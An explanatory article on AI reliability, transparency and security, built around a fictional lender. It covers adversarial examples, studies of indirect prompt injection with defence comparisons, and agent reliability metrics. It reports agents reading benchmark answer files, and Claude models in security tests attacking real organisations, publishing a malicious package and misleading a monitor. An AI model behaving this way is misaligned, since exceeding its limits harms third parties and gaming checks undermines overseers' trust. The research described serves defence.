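# How reliability and transparency problems in AI systems create security risks, and how the two are connected

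## What reliability, transparency and security mean for AI systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that ordinarily requires human intelligence, such as reading a document, recognising a face or judging whether a borrower will repay. *Reliability* is how dependably a system does its intended job over a stated period and under stated conditions. *Transparency* is the availability of information about its data, design, workings, tests and decisions. *Security* is protection against people who try to corrupt the system, disable it or steal what it holds. The three affect one another. An attacker can exploit a weakness that also causes occasional accidents, and both accidents and attacks are harder to notice when nobody can see why a system produces its outputs.

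### A lender and its model

In this fictional example, a lender receives 50,000 loan applications a year and screens them with a model. The model's *inputs* are the applicant's income, debts, years in the current job, repayment history and postcode. Its *output* is an estimate of the probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). The lender approves applications with an estimate below 10% and declines the rest, though a loan officer can overrule the result.

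The model learned its rule for turning inputs into output through *training* on records of old loans; nobody at the lender wrote it. A training program gives the model a past application and compares the model's predicted probability of default with whether the borrower defaulted. If the model put the chance of default at 4% and the borrower defaulted, the program adjusts the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the same application would get a slightly higher probability. The program repeats this across many thousands of loans. The lender then freezes the weights and runs new applications through the model.

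In the simplest kind of model each input has one weight. Suppose training produced this formula:

z = −3 + 4 × (debts ÷ yearly income) − 0.1 × (years in job)

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who owes half a year's income and has held a job for five years gets z = −1.5, which is a probability of about 18%, and the lender declines. If the applicant owed half as much, z would fall to −2.5 and the probability to about 8%, and the lender would approve. Anyone can read this model, but most modern AI uses neural networks. In these, data passes through layers of connected nodes, and each weight is the strength of one connection (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The largest models have billions or trillions of weights. The lender's neural network has a few hundred thousand, which is still far too many to read like the formula above.

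The lender also uses a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text, to read applicants' letters and bank statements. The model writes out intermediate reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers, which tends to improve results on complicated problems. The lender is also trying out an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps. The agent looks up credit files, emails applicants for missing payslips and sends the decision letters. Someone might question a wrong number from the screening model before acting on it, but the agent may have already sent a letter with the wrong decision.

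### Keeping the terms apart

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability, following an international standard, as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A lender's claim that its model is right 95% of the time therefore means little unless the lender also states the period and conditions, such as "on salaried applicants, in this country, over the coming year".

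*Robustness* is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change, whether accidentally or deliberately. A model trained on data from years of full employment can be very reliable while full employment lasts but have almost no robustness to a recession. NIST also includes performance in uses that nobody anticipated at the start, and notes that robustness can conflict with accuracy.

Transparency is the broadest of the remaining terms. The lender could publish a description of its training data, its error rates and a log of every decision, and still be unable to tell a declined applicant why they were turned down. That requires *explainability*, the ability to give people reasons for a system's outputs ("your debts are high for your income"). *Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal workings in terms people can understand. A researcher in this field would want to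 know which patterns inside the network raised the number. A lender can give reasons without anyone having looked inside the model, and those reasons may or may not be true.

Interpretability can mean different things in policy documents and research papers. NIST uses transparency for what happened, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why, in the sense of what the output means to the user. Bengio and colleagues use interpretability for people's understanding of a model's inner workings.

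### Faults, errors and failures

The most useful vocabulary for describing how systems go wrong is older than modern AI. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, brought together two research communities that had worked separately. Dependability researchers had realized that accidental faults were only part of their problem, and security researchers had realized that they focused too much on keeping secrets and too little on keeping systems intact and running.

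In their scheme, a *fault* causes an *error*, which is a wrong internal state, and an error can cause a *failure*, which is wrong behaviour that others see. Suppose a programmer at the lender forgot to convert foreign salaries into dollars. This fault lies dormant as long as every applicant earns dollars. When someone applies with a salary of six million yen, roughly 40,000 dollars, the fault becomes active, and the system now holds two errors: an income of six million dollars and a default probability close to zero. There is no failure yet, because a loan officer may spot the absurd figure or the applicant may withdraw. The failure occurs if the lender approves a loan it should have declined.

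The chain can then start again in any component that depends on the failed one, because that component receives the failure as an external fault. The near-zero probability goes to the lender's pricing program, which offers its lowest interest rate, and to the agent, which writes to congratulate the applicant. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that set off a warning from those that do not. This failure sets off no warning because every program downstream receives a number in the expected format.

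The scheme also covers malicious faults. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight criteria, including whether nature or people caused the fault, whether it comes from inside or outside the system, and whether anyone meant harm. They judged 31 of the 256 conceivable combinations likely, ranging from cosmic rays to Trojan horses. In their terms, an attack is a malicious fault from outside. To do damage, it usually needs a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets the external one take effect. In ordinary software, the vulnerability is typically an unintentional programming mistake, such as the missing currency conversion, which a fraudster could exploit by claiming a salary in yen.

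### Accidents and attackers

So an accident and an attack can follow the same chain through the same weakness, but they happen at different rates, which accounts for most of the difference between reliability work and security work. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) contrasts "Murphy's computer", which must keep working despite random mistakes, with "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent repeatedly causes the worst failure at the worst moment. The phrase "Satan's computer" comes from Anderson and Roger Needham.

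Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) give an example in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise on the line garbles the text, the checksum no longer matches and Bob knows there was an error. But an eavesdropper who deliberately alters the message can compute a new checksum that matches. The checksum still works as designed, which is to detect noise. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

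The same point can be put as arithmetic. Let L(x) be the lender's loss from an input x. For accidents, the figure that matters is the average loss over the inputs that ordinarily arrive:

expected loss = Σ P(x) × L(x)

where P(x) is how often x turns up. For an attacker, the relevant figure is the largest L(x) among the inputs that attacker can produce, and P(x) drops out.

Suppose one application in 100,000 triggers the currency fault, and each one costs the lender 20,000 dollars. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen past applications would miss the fault about nine times in ten. With 50,000 applications a year, the fault would occur once every two years on average, for an expected loss of 10,000 dollars a year, and the lender might reasonably decide to make other repairs first. But if a fraud ring learns how to cause the fault and files 300 applications in yen, every one of them triggers it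 and the lender loses six million dollars, even though the model and the fault haven't changed.

Accidents follow some distribution, but not necessarily the one in the lender's records, because a recession or a new kind of customer changes P(x), often without triggering an alarm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, links such ordinary shifts with silent failures and adversarial shifts with targeted exploitation. Attackers are limited in which inputs they can change. An applicant can type any salary into a form but cannot easily rewrite a credit file that an outside agency holds. A defender therefore has to work out which inputs an attacker can change, whereas a reliability engineer mostly considers which inputs are likely.

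Researchers disagree on whether intent separates safety from security. Lin and colleagues reserve "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack, while Bengio and colleagues also count malicious misuse as a safety problem. Intent is a good guide to which arithmetic applies but a much worse guide to where the weakness lies, since the fraud ring and the honest yen earner went through the same gap.

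### Why learned behaviour is harder to check

The currency fault sits on a particular line of a program, so a reviewer could find it and a programmer could correct it without changing anything else. Much the same is true of any rule that people write by hand. If the lender's policy were "decline when debts exceed 40% of income", a reviewer could read it, and a tester could try 39% and 41% and then stop, because the rule is certain to give the same result at 55% as at 41%.

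In a trained network, no single line of code contains the rule. If the old loan records include hardly any borrowers under 21, the network will still produce a score for a 20-year-old, but the score may be little better than chance. The fault lies partly in the records and partly in the training procedure, and its effects are spread across thousands of weights that are also used to score everyone else. The lender can retrain the network on better data, but this may change other decisions too.

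A lack of transparency first makes AI systems harder to review. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a general-purpose model gets from an input to an output, because the model represents information across many nodes at once. Methods for examining a model's internals depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

A test result on one input supports a conclusion about similar inputs only if the tester has reason to think the model treats them alike, and with a learned rule that reason is often missing. Researchers found, for instance, that they could get harmful answers out of safety-trained language models by putting the request in the past tense, a change a human reader would barely notice. Testing can still measure average performance on inputs like those in the test, which is what a lender wants for many purposes,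 but it cannot show that no input will make the model fail. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give the robust, quantified assurances about AI behaviour that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide.

A learned rule is hard to check when it is too large to read. The two-weight formula was also learned from data, but it is small enough that anyone can check it by hand.

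### Four concerns, and how NIST sorts them

For the lender, the ways things can go wrong come down to these:

- **Failure:** a factory town loses its main employer, and the model goes on approving loans there as if nothing had happened.
- **Input attack:** an applicant hides an instruction in a bank statement, and the language model that reads the statement recommends approval.
- **Tampering:** a contractor slips false records into the training data so that any applicant who names a certain employer gets a loan.
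- **Opacity:** the model declines a nurse with a spotless record, and neither the nurse, the loan officer nor the model's developers can tell why.

Opacity differs from the other three problems. It may not cause any wrong decisions itself, but it makes the others harder to find. NIST observes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is any of these.

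NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias controlled. NIST warns against treating these in isolation, although reliability, security and explainability are separate entries that an organisation could assign to different teams. It treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others, relates accountability and transparency to all the rest, and expects trade-offs, for which it offers no general solution. The list is still in use, though the framework is under revision. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a version for critical infrastructure.

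Other researchers group these properties differently. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts robustness and interpretability under "intrinsic security" because both concern the model itself, before anyone adds outside safeguards. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) keeps the properties separate and traces how damage spreads between them. It starts from integrity, which an attacker violates by altering a system or its outputs, and concludes that losing integrity can harm explainability, fairness, safety, accuracy, controllability and trustworthiness. Because the map is based on sorting published work, it shows how damage can spread but not how often it does. A security failure can also undermine transparency. If an attacker has corrupted the lender's model, the reasons it gives applicants may be worthless too.

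## How AI systems fail when nobody attacks them

### Changed conditions and accidental patterns

The lender's model keeps approving loans in the factory town because the application forms don't show that the factory has closed. The two-weight formula still gives an applicant with modest debts a default probability of about 8%. If, for illustration, 20% of such borrowers now default, the lender gets 20 defaults per 100 loans instead of the 8 it expected, and it finds out months later, when the repayments stop.

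This is *concept drift*, where the same inputs now go with different outcomes. In *covariate shift*, the relationship between inputs and outcomes holds but the mix of inputs changes, for instance because the lender starts advertising to students, who hardly appear in its old records. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list both as failures of a technical component, but they also describe failures in which every component seems to work. For example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Pan, Hong and Xie use the term *operational envelope* for the users, inputs, tools and conditions that a reliability claim covers, and hold that the evidence for the claim expires once any of these changes materially.

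A model is especially fragile if it has learned to rely on an accidental pattern, a problem researchers call *shortcut learning*. Suppose the lender's most careful branch typed job titles in capital letters. Its borrowers rarely defaulted, so the model learned to treat capitals as a sign of low risk. Tests don't reveal the problem, because the test records come from the same archive, where capitals do correlate with repayment. If the lender then introduces an online form that capitalises everything, the model underestimates every applicant's risk.

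### Varying runs and misplaced confidence

The screening model at least gives the same application the same score every time, but a language model may not. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks among them with some randomness. Setting the *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model always pick the most probable word, but its output can still vary. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. If two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

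A wrong answer also does more damage when the user has no sign that it may be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out. The chatbot gave no sign of uncertainty and had no way to pass the question to someone who knew the policy. The customer bought a full-price ticket on that advice, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

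### Errors that compound

Agents have a further difficulty, which is that they take many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and its chance of success drops below one half after 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it completes the 100 steps about 90% of the time. A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore make a long task feasible.

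The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Either assumption can be wrong, so the formula can understate or overstate the agent's success rate. An agent that catches and fixes half its errors has an effective success rate of 99.5% per step, or about 61% over 100 steps. But if the lender's agent files a payslip under the wrong applicant at step 10, every later step that reads the file uses wrong information. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long sessions had produced invented facts and hostile replies. Rabanser and colleagues cite this as a case of small instabilities growing. Simple multiplication also fails for teams of agents. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together.

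### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Developers usually compare agents by the share of tasks they complete, which is a poor measure of the problems above. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess their systems. They settled on four dimensions: *consistency* across repeated runs, *robustness* to small changes, *predictability* of success and failure, and *safety*, which here means only how bad the failures are.

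The Princeton team could not calculate the probability that an agent will work without failure, as classical reliability engineering would. That calculation requires an agreed definition of failure and a known range of demands. But an agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, and failure is hard to define when an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. The team therefore offers its twelve metrics as working measures until the theory is better developed.

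The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used its airline tasks, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the 26 verified ones.

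Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team then gave each agent five rewordings of every task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In separate trials, they made tool calls fail with 20% probability, and renamed data fields and changed date formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the record for broken rules, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity.

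Outcome consistency is the easiest metric to work through. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, the task scores

(2p − 1)²

Four successes in five give p = 0.8 and a score of 0.6² = 0.36. Three in five give only 0.04, and a task on which the agent succeeds exactly half the time gives 0. Five failures in five score a perfect 1, because the metric rewards agreement between runs whether or not they are right. (Five runs can't split evenly, and lucky streaks lift the average score of a true coin-flip task to 0.2, so the measured figures flatter erratic agents a little.)

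Suppose a lender uses two AI agents to process loan applications, and each succeeds in 80% of its runs. The first always handles salaried applicants correctly and always fails on the self-employed, who make up a fifth of applicants. It is perfectly consistent, so the lender can send the self-employed to a loan officer. The second has an 80% chance of success on every application. It will get the same application right five times in a row only about 33% of the time, and the lender can't identify a group of applicants to send to a loan officer instead.

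The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents, taken from the Princeton team's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Each score is an average over both benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Runs of the same task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Choice of actions | Runs use the same types of action, in similar proportions | 0.77–0.90 |
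| | Order of actions | Runs take their actions in a similar order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Time and cost vary little between runs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats and tool interfaces change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Wording | Accuracy holds up when the request is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
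| | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Confidence is near 100% for successes and near 0% for failures | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent rarely breaks a rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | The violations that do occur are minor | 0.39–0.88 |

### What the tests found

Agents' accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but their overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. The least accurate agent completed 17% of its tasks and the most accurate 80%, but their reliability scores differed less, at 0.69 and 0.85. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable than their predecessors.

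Consistency improved least. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order, and the cost of a run was hard to predict. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to reach a solution. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, better than ten of the other fourteen, largely because it failed the same tasks every time.

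In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with tools that timed out or returned errors, but several lost at least a fifth of their accuracy when a user phrased the same request differently. Tests that use neatly written instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will perform with the public.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 on discrimination, hardly better than chance. Even a perfectly calibrated agent can lack discrimination. If it reports 80% confidence on every loan application and gets 80% right, a loan officer can't use its confidence to decide which applications to check.

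Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The team left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster, as its own figures show. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a compliance score of 0.949 and a harm score of 0.375 for that model, where a lower harm score means more severe violations. Multiplying the violation rate (0.051) by the average severity (0.625) gives 0.03, which becomes a reassuring safety score of 0.97. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but this is hard to reconcile with the tracker, where ten of the fifteen agents have a harm score of 0.50 or lower, meaning their average violation was medium or worse on the team's scale.

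The paper lists several limitations. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. The team used only one *scaffold* (the program that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might produce a different profile. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be in normal use, and the choice of metrics is partly subjective. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, a single task shifts an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points.

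Agents can also exploit unintended flaws in a test. When the team audited its GAIA setup, it found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that many had visited websites hosting copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to both before publishing its final results. An agent that looks up answers will score well until it meets a question whose answer it can't look up, much as the lender's model did well until the new form arrived.

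### Test failures that became break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Nobody had intended to harm those organisations. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the environment had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits, and Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do.

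Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the information, came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and attacked it. It did this in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most programmers use to install Python software. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

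The other two incidents began when a model lost access to its target. In one, the test machine shut down on schedule, and an internal research model searched for it and broke into a stranger's system nearby. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own access to the target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into another organisation's machine and read personal information there.

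In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the open connection was the fault, the system's wrong picture of its surroundings was the error, and the break-in was the failure. An accident at one organisation therefore became an attack on others. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations it then knew of, and neither had noticed anything.

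In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because it had told the models that everything around them was simulated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also attributes the incidents to the supply chain, because the same outside firm had built all four tests. An operational failure explains the open connection, but not why the models continued after the evidence suggested that the systems were real. In September Anthropic revised its view and named two problems in the models, *biased reasoning* (reading evidence selectively to justify an action) and *recklessness* in pursuing the task.

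The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies labelled 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the systems as real in its chain of thought for about 1% of its actions. Misplaced confidence can't fully explain its behavior, however. When investigators replayed one decision with stronger signs that the target was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the rate of harmful actions stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original plan only after an explicit message that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

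Errors also built on one another. The model stopped 90% of the time when investigators reminded it, immediately before a harmful step, to stay within the named systems, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Anthropic found no single root cause, but it suspects an accidental pattern in training. Many training tasks take place in simulated environments, so a model may tend to conclude that it is in a simulation when the evidence is unclear. On the open internet, that conclusion was wrong. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

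The internal research model's behaviour varied from run to run. In one run, it stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models behave better. Investigators later replayed the run from that moment many times, letting the model take up to ten further actions each time. It stopped in 5.5% of the replays, so Anthropic had based its July conclusion on one unusual run.

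The models' reasoning could also mislead monitoring software. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the chain of thought led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

### Whether greater capability will solve the problem

Developers cannot yet count on better capability to make AI systems reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence, but no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep devising harder ones. Until agents are perfect, two models with the same accuracy can differ in exactly the way the two lending agents did. A model can also do well on its benchmark and badly on a slightly reworded version of it.

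The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. In the tracker, the six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. But part of that link comes from the metrics. The overall score uses the Brier score for predictability, and an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Such an agent would look more predictable as it became more accurate, without getting any better at telling its successes from its failures.

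In Anthropic's replications of the security tests, behaviour did not steadily improve as models became more capable either. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the testing program tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly wrote that the environment was simulated.

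Training choices seem to explain part of the difference. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released the other version, which its employees found more usable, but now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake.

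## How attackers cause failures through a system's inputs

An *input attack* uses an input crafted to make an unmodified system behave wrongly. The attacker changes only the application form or the documents sent with it, not the lender's model or its training records. The fraud ring that claimed salaries in yen relied on a programming mistake, but a trained model can be vulnerable without one, because a small change to an ordinary input may be enough to reverse its decision.

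### Average error and worst-case error

Developers usually test a model by measuring its average error:

average error = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Here f(x) is the model's decision on input x, and y is the correct decision. L is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and E averages over ordinary inputs, as the lender's expected loss did. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, a tester allows a change δ to every input, up to some size ε, and counts the worst outcome for each one:

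worst-case error = E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], where max runs over every δ no larger than ε

Suppose the lender's model decides 95 of 100 applications correctly, so its average error is 5%. Of those 95 decisions, 20 are refusals so close to the 10% cutoff that the applicants could have got a loan by claiming two extra years in their job. If ε allows that lie, the worst-case error is 25%. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it reduces the average error on past applications, few of which contain the lie.

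*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses the term *attack model* for a precise definition of the attacks a system should resist. The choice of ε is part of that definition.

### Adversarial examples

Spammers were early users of input attacks. Many spam filters gave each word a weight and summed the weights, and in 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and others pointed out that a spammer could get past them by inserting words typical of legitimate email. Neural networks are also vulnerable to such tricks, though many researchers still hoped otherwise as late as 2013. The arithmetic of a weighted sum partly explains this vulnerability.

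Take a model that scores an image by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker may change each input by at most e. The best plan is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way:

largest shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the mean absolute weight is 0.05 and each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 5. A person would hardly notice the difference in the image, but a shift of 5 in the lender's formula could raise z from −2.5 to 2.5 and the probability of default from 8% to 92%.

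Random changes of the same size do far less, because their effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.05, randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.01 typically shifts the score by about 0.05, a hundredth as much. A tester who tries random noise could therefore conclude that the model is very stable. The gap between random and deliberate changes widens with the number of inputs. In the lender's two-weight formula, changing both inputs by 0.01 shifts z by at most 0.041, so an applicant has to misstate the inputs by more to change the decision.

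When making small changes to an input, an attacker can treat a deep network as if it were a weighted sum. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that neural networks are "too linear" to resist such attacks, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. In place of the weights, the attacker uses the *gradient*, which measures how a tiny change in each input affects the model's error. The *fast gradient sign method* changes every input by a small amount, e, in whichever direction increases the error. In one test, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so users could not have relied on low confidence to spot the errors.

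Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and behave exactly like a weighted sum only within each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the line from an original image to its altered version and found that it crossed many regions, more than lines in random directions did. So the formula above can't predict how far a deep network's score will move, but attackers can still succeed by combining many small, coordinated changes.

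Attackers can sometimes cause failures without seeing a model's weights. Jiang and colleagues describe attacks that send a model many queries, and others that find an input that fools a substitute model and then use it on the target. Attackers can also alter physical objects. Researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle that Google's software classified as a rifle from every angle, and the security company McAfee got a Tesla to drive 50 mph over the limit by sticking a two-inch strip of tape on a speed sign. Outside the laboratory, however, a slight rotation or change in lighting can make an attack fail.

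According to Jiang and colleagues, *adversarial training* is still the most effective defence for image models. At each step, the training program searches for the input change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed input. This targets the worst-case formula directly, but the search can miss the most damaging change. Jiang and colleagues also find that defences tuned to a fixed set of attacks are often less effective against attackers who adapt.

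### Instructions hidden in data

The lender's language model receives its instructions and the applicant's bank statement as one stretch of text. Developers can mark where the statement begins and train the model to treat it only as information, but nothing forces the model to keep the two apart. If the statement contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. Attacks that exploit this are called *indirect prompt injection*. The attacker does not need to compute a gradient and can add as much text as the document will hold. An agent may also act on the instruction, for instance by emailing someone's credit file to a stranger.

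In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks succeed. They gave agents 40 tasks, such as fixing software, organising files and setting up servers. The agents worked by typing commands in sealed environments. The team wrote 56 attacks with goals that included stealing passwords, corrupting data and installing malicious software. They hid the instructions in places an agent might look, such as a file, a file name or a program's output. They tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 of them without any defence.

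With no defenses in place, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, according to a language model that read the record of each run. It counted an attack as successful only if the hidden text influenced what the agent did. Automatic checks for evidence such as a stolen file or an altered login found a success rate of 15.4%. Comparison with human reviewers showed that the language model tended to miss successful attacks, so 19.6% may be too low.

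Attack success rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness. More capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the hidden instruction as a necessary part of the job, and it finished the user's own task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

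The team then tested defences on five models, using 20 of the attacks and up to ten tasks where agents had been especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| A separate "guard" model that screens text (two tested) | 43.8% and 44.0% |
| Rewording outside text before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Labels around outside text that state where it came from | 25.7% |
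| Explicit instructions to the agent not to obey outside text | 14.3% |

The defence that used the fewest resources worked best, but its effect on ordinary work varied. Task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points for one Gemini model and fell by 16.9 points for one Gemma model. Rewording slightly helped the attacker against two of the five models. The guard models did badly, perhaps because their developers built them to screen conversations, while these instructions were in files and program output.

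These rates don't carry over directly to other systems. When the team replayed 456 successful attacks against the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since an attack that succeeded once might fail on a second try even with the same tool. The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4, also predates the GPT-5.5 that Rabanser and colleagues tested. The team ran the same 20 attacks with and without each defence, while a real attacker could rewrite an attack until it succeeded.

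*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

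Even at a success rate of 0.5%, attackers can get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 139 attempts. In practice, the chance of success depended on the behaviour. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and got it to carry out 13 of 37 harmful behaviours, but never the other 24. The risk is therefore higher than the average for some tasks and lower for others, and an attacker can choose the easy ones. Attacks that beat this model also worked 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models tested, so a lender that switched models might still be vulnerable to the same text.

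Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

### A defence with a proof

Adversarial training and warnings in the instructions cannot guarantee that every attack will fail. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the decision. The best-known one for large networks is *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. Other researchers had proposed it with looser guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then proved the tightest guarantee possible from the vote shares alone in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

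The method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to every number in each copy, runs all the copies through the model and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. If the winning answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the final answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the input by less than

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

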